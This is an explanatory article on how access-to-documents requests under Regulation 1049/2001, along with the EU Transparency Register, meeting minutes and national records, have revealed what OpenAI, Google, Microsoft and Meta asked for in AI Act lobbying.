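# How access-to-documents requests add to the EU Transparency Register on AI lobbying

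## What does the Transparency Register show about AI lobbying, and what can an access request add?

The EU Transparency Register is a public database of the organisations that lobby the European Union's institutions. It is run jointly by the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which amend and adopt them. Companies, trade associations, consultancies and campaign groups use it to declare their interests, lobbying staff and spending. It does not hold the papers they give to officials. Anyone who wants those has to file an access request under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. The press often calls these freedom of information requests. Journalists, researchers and campaigners have filed them repeatedly to find out what technology companies wanted from the AI Act.

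The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Parliament and Council adopted it in 2024. The law sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, places few requirements on most others, and imposes the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Innovation or irrelevance*, an account of technology lobbying by the Dutch research group SOMO, gives employment, law enforcement and access to essential services as examples of high-risk areas. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to decide which rules would apply to general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses. Lobbying continued after the law passed, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus.

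### What the register and the meeting lists hold

A company's register entry gives its yearly budget for lobbying the EU, often as a band such as €300,000 to €399,999. It also gives the number of lobbyists in full-time equivalents, the trade associations the company belongs to and the lobbying firms it hires. Since September 2021, organisations that class themselves as non-commercial have declared their whole budget and their main funders instead, so readers cannot use the register to compare a company's lobbying budget with a campaign group's.

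Registrants supply all of these figures themselves. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German campaign group LobbyControl, counts more than 17,500 organisations on the register, including over 8,250 companies and trade associations, and objects that nobody can fine registrants for false data. In 2025 LobbyControl and its Brussels counterpart, Corporate Europe Observatory, reported suspicious entries to the register's staff. The review that followed changed declarations by €47.7 million in total. Only €2.45 million of this was added, and the rest was subtracted through lower figures or the removal of entries, although both groups worry a good deal about companies that declare too little.

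Subject to that caution, the largest technology companies' declared yearly budgets in May 2026 were more than €10 million for Meta, €9 million for Amazon, €8 million for Apple and €7 million for Microsoft. Google spent €4.5 million, according to Kitson's *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (2026), which reports on a Financial Times analysis. Amazon's growth stands out, as it declared only €1.75 million in 2020. For the whole digital industry, Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, again from research by the two campaign groups.

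Each of these sums covers all of a company's lobbying in Brussels, including on competition rules, privacy law and content moderation. The declared total is not broken down by individual law, so nobody can work out from the register how much Google or Microsoft spent on the AI Act.

Records of meetings give more direct evidence of AI lobbying. The Commission publishes who met its senior officials, when, and on what topic, and researchers combine these lists with the register. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the Financial Times did so for the period since the 2024 European election, adding the Parliament's meeting records, and found 302 meetings for Google, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon. Kitson cites a count for 2025 to September 2026 that puts OpenAI and Anthropic, both far younger companies, among the American firms with the most Commission meetings.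 AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to the campaign groups' analysis in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

The most useful count for the AI Act is in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, which covers 2023, when negotiators were working on the final text. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year. Companies and trade associations had 84, civil society groups 12, and academics or research institutes one. Google alone had ten with Commissioners and their cabinets (a Commissioner's personal staff). In the Parliament, members had registered 277 meetings on AI by 12 October, 185 of them with industry. The group found these by searching two fields of each record for "AI" and similar words, so a meeting about the AI Act that an MEP filed under "digital policy" would be missing.

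Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, but an imbalance of 84 to 12 is too large for the group's choice of categories to explain much of it. The count's main limit is that it doesn't record what anyone asked for. The subject line "AI Act" could apply to a company that wanted the whole law scrapped or one that wanted a single definition changed.

### What the published minutes add

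Since 1 January 2025, two decisions of 4 December 2024 have required the Commission to publish minutes of meetings with lobbyists, as well as names and topics. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* covers Commissioners and their cabinets. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* covers managers, from the Secretary-General down to heads of unit, and forbids them to meet lobbyists who should be on the register but are not. Commissioners and their cabinets were already under that rule. The campaign group The Good Lobby puts the number of officials who must publish at 1,500, up from about 400.

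Within two weeks of the meeting, the date, place, participants and subject must be published online, along with a single document setting out the main points, the positions each side expressed and any conclusions.

One set of these minutes concerns the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. In May 2025, when the final draft was already late, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met Werner Stengg, an official in technology Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's cabinet. *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code* (Kroet, 2025) reported from the minutes that the companies wanted the code to be "as simple as possible", without redundant reporting. They also wanted enough time after publication to carry out their commitments, and warned that the code should not go beyond the Act.

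That is an improvement, because Corporate Europe Observatory had to file an access request to get the minutes showing what Microsoft told the Commission at a meeting in March 2023. Still, none of the lines Kroet quotes identifies a commitment that the six companies wanted removed from the code or includes replacement wording. Companies put such details in position papers, emails and attachments, which neither decision requires officials to publish.

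Staff below head of unit also have no duty to publish their meetings. The rules exclude chance encounters and meetings at which an outsider supplies facts, data or expertise that the Commission specifically asked for. This last exemption could be wide in AI, where officials depend on companies for technical knowledge. Both decisions state that they do not affect the right to request documents under Regulation 1049/2001.

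### How a request works, step by step

Fanta (2026), a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, used that right in February 2026 to seek more detail than a set of published minutes gave. He asked the Commission's trade department for everything else it held on four meetings that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič and his cabinet had arranged with Meta, Amazon and Apple, including emails, transcripts and internal reports. His request did not mention the AI Act, but it shows how the procedure normally works.

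*Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2001) gives the right of access to EU institutions' documents to every EU citizen, and to any person or organisation with a residence or registered office in a member state. The institutions may also grant access to others. Applicants must write in an official EU language and describe the documents precisely enough for staff to find them, but they do not have to give a reason.

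The law defines a document broadly, as "any content whatever its medium" about the institution's policies, activities or decisions. This includes papers the institution received as well as those it wrote, so people can request a company's position paper. *Public access to documents* (2026), a European Parliament resolution on how the law is working, points out that text messages count when they concern official business. The right does not cover answers or explanations, so if nobody took notes on a phone call, there is nothing to request. In *Making the Right to EU Documents a Reality*, Rachel Hanna of the campaign group Access Info Europe warns that the Commission automatically deletes emails after six months if staff have not registered them.

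The institution registers the request and then has 15 working days to reply. At the Commission, the department that holds the file handles the request. For the AI Act, this is usually DG CONNECT, which drafted it. In exceptional cases, such as a request for a very large number of documents, the department may take 15 more working days, but it must tell the applicant in advance and give detailed reasons. The trade department registered Fanta's request on 19 February, the day he sent it, so its reply was due on 12 March. That day, it extended the deadline to 7 April, writing that it needed to consult other departments.

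When a requested document comes from a company, officials must ask the company whether disclosure would harm certain interests that the law protects, unless the answer is already clear. The institution then decides whether to release the document, and the company cannot veto that decision.

An institution can respond to a request by releasing the document in full, refusing access with reasons, or granting partial access, with some passages blacked out. If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest. Fanta received ten documents and an index. Four were requests for meetings, two concerned cancellations at Commissioner level, three were minutes, and one was a briefing for a meeting with Apple's chief executive in Davos. Eight of the ten have "Redacted" in their file names, and the other two are minutes.

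After a full or partial refusal, an applicant has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application, which asks the institution to reconsider. An applicant can also file one if the institution does not reply by the deadline. The European Commission assigns these reviews to a team in its Secretariat-General, so that the department that gave the first answer does not review its own decision. The team has 15 working days and may extend once by another 15. With extensions at both the initial and confirmatory stages, the institution has up to 60 working days in total, or about twelve weeks, and the Commission often misses its deadlines.

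According to the European Parliament, the Commission received 6,938 initial requests in 2024 but only 641 confirmatory applications, which ask it to review its initial response. It granted full or partial access in 60% of the reviews, so asking for one is usually worth the effort, even if partial access sometimes reveals only a few extra lines.

If the institution refuses or fails to reply a second time, the applicant can either complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the General Court of the EU. The Ombudsman is an independent body that investigates and can recommend disclosure but not order it. The court can annul the refusal, but the Parliament's resolution describes this route as extremely lengthy and costly, with legal fees high enough to put people off.

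### The grounds for refusal

Article 4 of the regulation lists the exceptions. Four of them matter most for lobbying papers, and the decision-making exception works differently before and after the institution has made its decision.

| Exception | Test for refusing | Does it yield to an overriding public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| International relations | Disclosure would undermine them | No |
| Personal data | Disclosure would undermine a person's privacy or integrity | No |
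| Commercial interests, including intellectual property | Disclosure would undermine them | Yes |
| Decision-making, before the decision | Disclosure would seriously undermine the process | Yes |
| Decision-making, after the decision | Same test, but only for opinions for internal use | Yes |

Article 4 also protects public security, defence and economic policy, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. It protects legal advice, court proceedings, inspections and audits unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Hanna argues that to refuse access on any of these grounds, an institution has to show how disclosure would specifically and actually harm the protected interest.

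Whether an institution can withhold a company's position paper depends heavily on timing. While a decision is pending, the exception for decision-making can cover papers that came from outside. Once the institution has decided, the exception covers only opinions for internal use within the institution, and a lobbyist's paper hardly fits that description. The remaining grounds for withholding material are mostly commercial interests, which the institution has to weigh against the public interest in disclosure, and the names of individuals. Papers are therefore harder to obtain while the text can still change, which is when a company's demands are most useful to campaigners. But under the regulation, access should be wider when institutions are making laws, and papers received during a legislative procedure should be directly accessible, subject to the same exceptions.

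### AsktheEU.org

An applicant can email a request to the department, but other people then see the papers only if the applicant or the institution publishes them. The website AsktheEU.org forwards a request to the EU body and automatically publishes the request, the correspondence and the reply, along with the applicant's name. If 15 working days pass without an answer, it sends the institution a reminder, and applicants can file a confirmatory application through the same page. Fanta's exchange with the trade department is on the site, including the letter extending the deadline.

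Two non-profit organisations run AsktheEU.org: Access Info Europe, a human rights group in Madrid, and mySociety, which develops the software. Darbishire (2015), the director of Access Info Europe, recalls in *AsktheEU.org and the EU Institutions* that the group launched the site on 28 September 2011. mySociety's *A decade and 10K FOI requests* marked the site's tenth anniversary and its 10,000th request. The *AsktheEU.org Guide for Public Officials* says the site helps civil servants because they are less likely to have to answer the same question twice.

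### Who is out of reach

Regulation 1049/2001 applies to the Parliament as an institution, but Corporate Europe Observatory notes that access requests cannot compel individual MEPs to disclose information about their meetings. This is a serious gap for AI lobbying because, according to an analysis that Kitson reports, the large technology companies put more effort into contacts with elected representatives than with the Commission's departments.

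The regulation also does not cover national governments, although their ministers and diplomats negotiate EU laws in the Council. Each country has its own access law, and the European Parliament acknowledges that some countries require more openness than the EU does. A lobbying paper sent only to national governments therefore has to be requested under national law. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained company papers from the final AI Act negotiations by requesting them from the Swedish government.

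## What did the requests reveal about OpenAI?

On 20 June 2023, TIME magazine published a seven-page paper in which OpenAI told EU officials how it wanted the AI Act changed. TIME had obtained the paper from the Commission through access requests, along with official records of meetings in June 2022 and on 31 March 2023. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) contrasted these documents with the public statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had spent the previous month touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation.

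Perrigo reported that several amendments OpenAI had proposed were in the "final text" of the law. That text was the negotiating position Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. Parliament, Council and Commission still had to agree on a compromise, so a separate check is needed to establish whether the Act adopted in 2024 contains those amendments.

### What OpenAI told officials

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, as Lee and Chaudhry note in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*. In April 2022, a draft report in Parliament proposed to classify many text and video generators as high-risk. In June, France, which then chaired the Council, proposed rules for general-purpose systems.

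That same month, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, they asked how they could help and said they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. An anonymous Commission official told Perrigo that OpenAI seemed afraid of "overregulation" and that it had not said what good regulation would look like.

In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials the *OpenAI White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. A company spokesperson told TIME that policymakers had asked for OpenAI's input. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and the paper mostly discusses the earlier language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E.

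At the meeting on 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. One employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", the company's term for releasing a model and adjusting it as the public uses it. OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct the model to refuse some requests, such as explaining how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had already got around such refusals with carefully worded prompts. The passages he quotes from the meeting record include no request to change the law, so the claim that OpenAI lobbied for weaker rules depends mainly on the white paper.

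### The white paper's requests, and what became of them

OpenAI's main concern was that the Act might treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. It argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The French text exempted providers that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons" to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this condition would discourage companies from looking for misuse. It wanted to delete the condition and exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

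The objection is fair, but OpenAI's wording would also have let a company keep its exemption even if it knew that customers were misusing its model, as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable".

Parliament's June 2023 text did not make general-purpose systems high-risk by default. Instead, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, it added Article 28b on "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have had to demonstrate these models' reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. OpenAI told TIME that it supported a separate category for foundation models.

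Under the 2024 Act, a general-purpose system is still, by default, high-risk only when a company intends it for a high-risk use. But Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds risk assessment and incident reporting for the most powerful models. Most of these duties took effect in August 2025, the date given in OpenAI's *A primer on the EU AI Act*. OpenAI therefore avoided the high-risk label but still came under rules that were not in the 2021 proposal.

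In the white paper, OpenAI also asked Parliament to drop an amendment from its April 2022 draft report. The amendment would have made a system high-risk if it generated text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or certain realistic audio and video of people. OpenAI warned that it would cover GPT-3 and DALL-E simply because they could theoretically produce such content. The company suggested relying on the Act's labelling rules in Article 52 and strengthening them if necessary, for instance through watermarks.

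OpenAI got almost exactly what it had asked for on this point. Parliament left the amendment out of its June 2023 text and instead required providers of generative models to make clear that AI had produced the content. The 2024 Act's labelling rules, in Article 50, require providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way.

OpenAI did less well with its request on safety updates. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act's requirements, and must repeat this conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". OpenAI wanted changes made for safety not to count as substantial modifications, provided that nobody could reasonably expect them to harm health, safety or fundamental rights. If harm emerged, the provider would have to reverse the change and pass a new assessment before trying again. Perrigo's summary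 leaves out this safeguard and a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that the assessments might not apply to it, since it mainly supplied general-purpose systems.

Neither Parliament's text nor the 2024 Act contains a general exemption for safety updates. Both narrow the definition of a substantial modification to changes the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. A company can benefit from planning regular safety updates in advance, but an urgent, unplanned fix that affects compliance still requires a new assessment.

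The last group of requests concerned education and employment. The 2021 proposal listed "advertising vacancies" and "assessing students" among the high-risk uses, and OpenAI feared this would cover software that helps people draft job descriptions or exam questions. It proposed limiting both categories to systems with a "material impact" on a person's opportunities. It agreed that a system should count as high-risk if an employer relied on it as a main input for hiring decisions.

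Parliament's text replaced "advertising vacancies" with the placing of targeted job advertisements, and made the listed uses high-risk only if they posed a significant risk of harm. The 2024 Act has similar wording on job advertisements. Under its Article 6(3), a listed system can also fall outside the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Neither text mentions job descriptions or exam questions, but most tools for drafting them should now be exempt from the high-risk category.

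### Did the lobbying work?

Perrigo concluded that OpenAI's effort "appears to have been a success". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, read the white paper for TIME and agreed: "They got what they asked for." In her view, OpenAI had tried to hide a financial interest in weaker rules by presenting AI as useful to the public.

Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, read the paper as a plea to let the company regulate itself. He found it inconsistent that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected to proposals to make them a legal minimum. He also thought the new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

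An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had described its approach to deploying GPT-3 safely and commented on the then-current draft of the Act. The spokesperson added that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that OpenAI still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

Chander and Leufer are right that some of the changes closely match the requests. A match proves that the company wanted the change and, if the dates are known, that officials had its request before lawmakers changed the text, but it cannot prove that the request caused the change. Lawmakers may have heard the same argument from others or reached the same view themselves. For example, the 2024 Act allows the Commission to remove uses from the high-risk list, as OpenAI had wanted in one of the white paper's smaller points. But OpenAI was only endorsing an amendment that the Czech presidency of the Council had already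 proposed in July 2022.

Google, Microsoft and the US government shared OpenAI's main demand. Both companies had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. In October 2022, the US government warned European officials in a paper that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

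The sequence of events also makes it harder to establish that the white paper had a direct effect. OpenAI sent it to the Commission and the Council, but the changes that Perrigo credits to it appeared in Parliament's text. The Council at first moved away from what OpenAI wanted. Its December 2022 position kept the condition on misuse that OpenAI wanted deleted. It also extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk ones, a change that Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) also describes.

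The two lead negotiators in Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were still unpersuaded six months after OpenAI sent the paper. In March 2023, they proposed to classify systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced complex texts without human oversight. The conservative MEP Axel Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities, and Parliament dropped the idea over the following months.

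Corporate Europe Observatory found that lobbying of MEPs peaked that same March, with 67 registered meetings on AI. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each had four, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, recalled that OpenAI showed her what ChatGPT could do, assured her that the company was doing all it could for safety and asked for "flexibility". If OpenAI changed minds in Parliament, it probably did so in meetings like these, which access requests to the Commission can't document.

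The requests most specific to OpenAI are a better test of its own influence. The Council's position did not include OpenAI's replacement wording on misuse, and neither of the later texts included its exemption for safety updates. The demand OpenAI shared with Google and Microsoft succeeded. This suggests that OpenAI joined an industry campaign that got much of what it wanted, and there is much less evidence that OpenAI changed the law on its own. An internal email in which an official credited the white paper for a change, or a draft that copied the paper's wording, would be stronger evidence that it did.

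### The request for DG CONNECT's records

Margarida da Silva, a researcher at SOMO, had asked for much of the same material before TIME's article appeared. She filed her request, *Exchanges with OpenAI*, through AsktheEU.org on 4 May 2023, asking for DG CONNECT's reports of its meetings with OpenAI and all correspondence between them. The Commission registered the request as case 2023/2602 the same day.

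| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 May | DG CONNECT extends its deadline to 20 June, citing a large number of documents |
| 20 June | It writes that it will miss the new deadline |
| 10 August | Da Silva complains that she has waited nearly 70 working days |
| 11 August | DG CONNECT replies that the case is at its last step and an answer "is about to come" |
| 26 September | Still without an answer, she files a confirmatory application |
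| 18 October | The Secretariat-General extends the deadline for its review to 10 November |
| After 10 November | It misses that deadline too, and the documents follow later |

Between June and August, the page also shows the same apology more than a dozen times, each citing a 20 July deadline that no earlier message had set. Including the review, the Commission took more than six months to handle the request, although the law allows about twelve weeks.

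TIME published its article on 20 June, the day DG CONNECT missed its first extended deadline. The Commission had therefore already released records of the June 2022 and March 2023 meetings to a journalist, but da Silva waited at least another 20 weeks for records of meetings on what seem to be the same occasions. By the end of that wait, the negotiations on the Act were almost over, and the three institutions reached a political agreement in December.

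The release contained ten files, including the Commission's reply and a list of the documents it had identified. Four are back-to-office reports, which are officials' internal notes of meetings. They cover a meeting in San Francisco and meetings on 13 April 2022, 16 June 2022 and 31 March 2023, the last with Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT. Two more files appear to be comments on the Commission's 2020 AI white paper, published before it proposed the Act.

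The April report shows that OpenAI was in contact with DG CONNECT two months before the meeting that TIME calls the first in Brussels. Another file on the April meeting is labelled "Open AI and A2". In *Meetings on the AI Act*, a request for records of lobbying on the law, Vranken (2023) asked about three DG CONNECT units, including A2. The April meeting was therefore probably a working-level meeting with a unit that dealt with the Act. The file names do not show whether it took place online or in person. If it was online, TIME's description of the June meeting is still correct.

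None of the ten files is clearly labelled as OpenAI's September 2022 white paper, although DG CONNECT may have released it under another name. The public copy carries a Commission registration stamp dated 11 May 2023, about eight months after OpenAI sent the paper and a week after da Silva filed her request. Officials may have registered the paper only because someone had asked for it, or the stamp may belong to a second copy. If the paper came by email and stayed unregistered for that long, it could have been deleted under the Commission's six-month rule before anyone knew to request it.

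### Requests about later meetings

Public meeting lists helped applicants target their requests. Also on 4 May 2023, da Silva asked DG Competition for reports of its meetings with OpenAI, including those disclosed in the Transparency Register.

On 31 May 2023, OpenAI met the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, then the Commissioner for competition and digital policy. Henning (2023) filed the request *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI* and received redacted copies of the minutes, two briefings, an email and correspondence about OpenAI's request for the meeting.

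In a second request, *Meetings on the AI Act*, Vranken (2023) of Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the cabinet's meeting with OpenAI on 31 March. Officials sent him papers on the 31 May meeting instead, and released the March minutes only after he pointed out the mistake.

A request about a meeting on 21 March 2024 between OpenAI and Olivier Guersent, the head of DG Competition, produced much less. In *Meeting with OpenAI 21 March 2024*, Da Silva (2025) asked for the minutes and all correspondence. She received a letter of reply and two redacted emails about arranging the meeting with OpenAI's general counsel, but no file labelled as minutes.

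Since the Commission began publishing minutes in 2025, basic information about such meetings has been available much faster. OpenAI met the office of Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief, on 24 September 2025. Fifteen days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025) quoted notes of the meeting. According to the notes, OpenAI complained of "difficulties" in competing with entrenched companies and urged regulators to stop large platforms from locking in their customers.

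## What did the requests reveal about Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral?

Most of what access requests have revealed about Google, Microsoft and Meta comes from three studies that Corporate Europe Observatory published in February 2023, November 2023 and April 2025, the last co-written with LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and tend to count any change a company wanted as a defeat for the public, so the documents they quote are more reliable than their conclusions. Some of those documents came from the Commission, but several of the most detailed had been sent to national governments.

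### Google and Microsoft before ChatGPT

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) draws on documents from access requests, about a dozen interviews, and data on MEPs' meetings from Parltrack, a project that collects the Parliament's records. Schyns writes that some of the documents came from "the Council of Europe" through Sweden's representation in Brussels. This must mean the Council of the EU, since the Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation in Strasbourg.

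Google gave the clearest statement of a company's position in a paper it sent to the Commission on 11 July 2022, two months before OpenAI's white paper. It argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", and that the Act's requirements on data, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Google also complained to Commission officials that France's proposal "completely shifts the burden" to providers of these systems. Officials pointed out that a provider could escape the duties by stating that its system cannot be used for high-risk purposes, which, according to the minutes, also worried Google.

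Microsoft explained this position in an open letter to the Czech presidency of the Council, writing that a provider who does not know what a tool is for cannot comply with any of the high-risk requirements. This argument has some merit, since nobody can check whether training data suits a use that nobody has chosen yet. But a small company that builds a recruitment tool on Microsoft's or Google's model cannot inspect the training data either. The documentation duties in the 2024 Act solve part of this problem.

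The Microsoft documents from the Commission are less informative. On 9 July 2021, the company's lobbyists met Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT. Schyns cites the minutes as evidence that Microsoft warned of harm to small firms, but the line quoted records only that the two sides discussed "the possible impact on start-ups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises), without attributing a view to either. An email of 26 April 2021, days after the Commission proposed the Act, is better evidence of Microsoft's views. In it, the company asked for a meeting about "the right balance on the regulatory front" and about Europe's position relative to China, "where AI is less regulated".

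The Council minutes show that the companies were partly defending the Commission's original proposal against additions, rather than simply weakening the law. At a meeting on 17 May 2022, when governments were debating France's plans for general-purpose AI, some governments welcomed the plans, while others wanted the regulation not to cover such systems at all. According to the minutes, the Commission had originally seen no need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated". Google's position in July 2022 was therefore close to the Commission's starting point.

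Schyns expected the negotiations to produce no strict obligations for general-purpose AI and prematurely called this a victory for the technology companies. Four months later, Parliament voted for duties on foundation models, and the final Act contains a version of them.

Google and Meta did not respond to questions about the study, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" a request for comment. The two later studies report no answer from any of the three companies.

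### Papers from the Swedish government

In October 2021, Facebook told the cabinet of Commissioner Thierry Breton that it was in touch with member states and MEPs about the AI Act, according to minutes Schyns obtained. Such contact became more important in the second half of 2023, when Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Google, Microsoft and Meta sent papers to national governments, which Regulation 1049/2001 does not cover. For its November 2023 study, Corporate Europe Observatory requested these papers from the Swedish government and published them in full.

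The group does not explain why it chose Sweden, but Swedish law suits the purpose. The Freedom of the Press Act, part of the constitution, gives the public a right to see official documents, including letters and papers a ministry receives from outside, unless a secrecy rule applies. When a company sends the same paper to many governments, a request in one country with an open access law is enough to make it public.

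Meta's contribution was the most elaborate. Trilogue negotiators work from a four-column table that shows the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of each article, followed by the draft agreement. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the same format, but with "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column. Meta reworded dozens of articles and sub-articles and gave reasons for each change. An official who agreed could have copied the wording straight into the negotiating document. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that rights groups lack the resources to produce anything comparable, which seems right.

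In early September 2023, Google wrote that the Act should cover only "the most capable foundation models", and only when companies put them to high-risk uses. Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's, but wanted to exempt foundation models that a company develops without placing them on the market. The companies also made narrower requests in the papers, with mixed success.

| Issue | What the companies wanted | The 2024 Act |
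|---|---|---|
| Independent experts to help check foundation models | Microsoft: remove the references to them | Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, but need not use outside experts |
| Disclosure of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta: drop it | Providers must publish a summary of the training data |
| Reporting on environmental impact | Microsoft: cover only energy efficiency; Google and Meta also objected | Providers must document energy consumption |
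| Telling people that they are dealing with AI or its output | Microsoft: only for images, audio and video; Google: only for deepfakes | Covers chatbots and synthetic text as well |
| Systems on the high-risk list that a provider considers harmless | Microsoft: keep the assessment in-house and show it to authorities on request | Providers do this, but must also register the system |

The US government sided with Microsoft on outside experts, suggesting in August 2023 that they need only be "sufficiently" independent. The companies had the least success on copyright. Microsoft had called the disclosure rule "disproportionate and burdensome", Google had called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta had argued that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright".

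Corporate Europe Observatory also concludes from the Swedish papers that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the trilogues. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft sent governments an "updated position" asking them to regulate only "the most capable category of models". Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for very capable models. The timing is consistent with the group's conclusion, and the group also refers to emails. But Google had asked for a focus on "the most capable" models more than a month before Microsoft did, so Microsoft's wording does not show that anyone had leaked the new plan. A few days after Microsoft's update, Google urged negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, comparing it to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

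### The Code of Practice

The AI Act left many details of the duties on general-purpose models to the Code of Practice. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment, according to Euronews (2025). In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes the opposite problem. Its interviewees said that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, while some 350 other organisations could not attend and never received the minutes.

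The study's documents include papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states about the second draft. That draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers had to assess and reduce. Both companies used identical wording to ask for this risk to become optional. The third draft made the change, requiring providers to look for such discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

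The identical wording is good evidence that the two competitors worked from a common text, perhaps from a trade association. As with OpenAI's white paper, the match does not prove that the drafters acted because of that wording, though it is much closer than most.

The third draft also softened the rules on copyright. It replaced the requirement for "copyright due diligence" on third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier rules would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. In a paper for the Swedish ministry responsible for AI, the business federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the Code. Meta described the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper.

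How the two groups got these papers is less clear than in 2023. They write that they have "seen" the Google and Microsoft papers, without mentioning an access request, and do not say where Meta's came from. The papers could have come from a request to a government or from a leak. The Commission did not reply to the groups' questions before publication.

### Germany's lobby register

Some of Google's papers on the Code were available without a request or a leak, through Germany's lobby register. The register covers lobbying of the federal government and the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Companies list the rules they want to influence and upload their main position papers, with the date and recipient of each.

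Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) is Google's entry on the Code. By 31 March 2025 it listed six papers totalling 130 pages. The longest, at 102 pages, went to the economy ministry on 15 January 2025. On 17 February, Google sent two papers to the finance ministry and a single page in German, *AI Act Code of Practice*, to members of the Bundestag. In that page, Google warned that the Code could upset the balance the Act had struck between innovation and compliance.

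The shorter paper for the finance ministry, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, sets out Google's objections in two pages. Google argued that the drafters were reviving ideas lawmakers had already rejected. It said that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks, and that detailed disclosure of training infrastructure and energy use would create security vulnerabilities. It proposed giving model sizes in bands instead of exact numbers. Several of these points continue the arguments of 2023, now directed at the Code.

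Google also recommended that copyright due diligence "be subject to 'reasonable efforts'", a phrase that appeared in the third draft a few weeks later. Lawyers often use this phrase, so the match is weaker evidence than the shared sentence on discrimination. But the recommendation supports the campaigners' account of what Google wanted on copyright, which anyone can check against the company's own paper.

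The German register has gaps too. It covers only "fundamental" statements, so it leaves out emails and meeting notes. Publication is not immediate either. The papers' reference numbers suggest that Google uploaded the 102-page document on 10 March 2025, almost eight weeks after sending it, though many access requests take longer.

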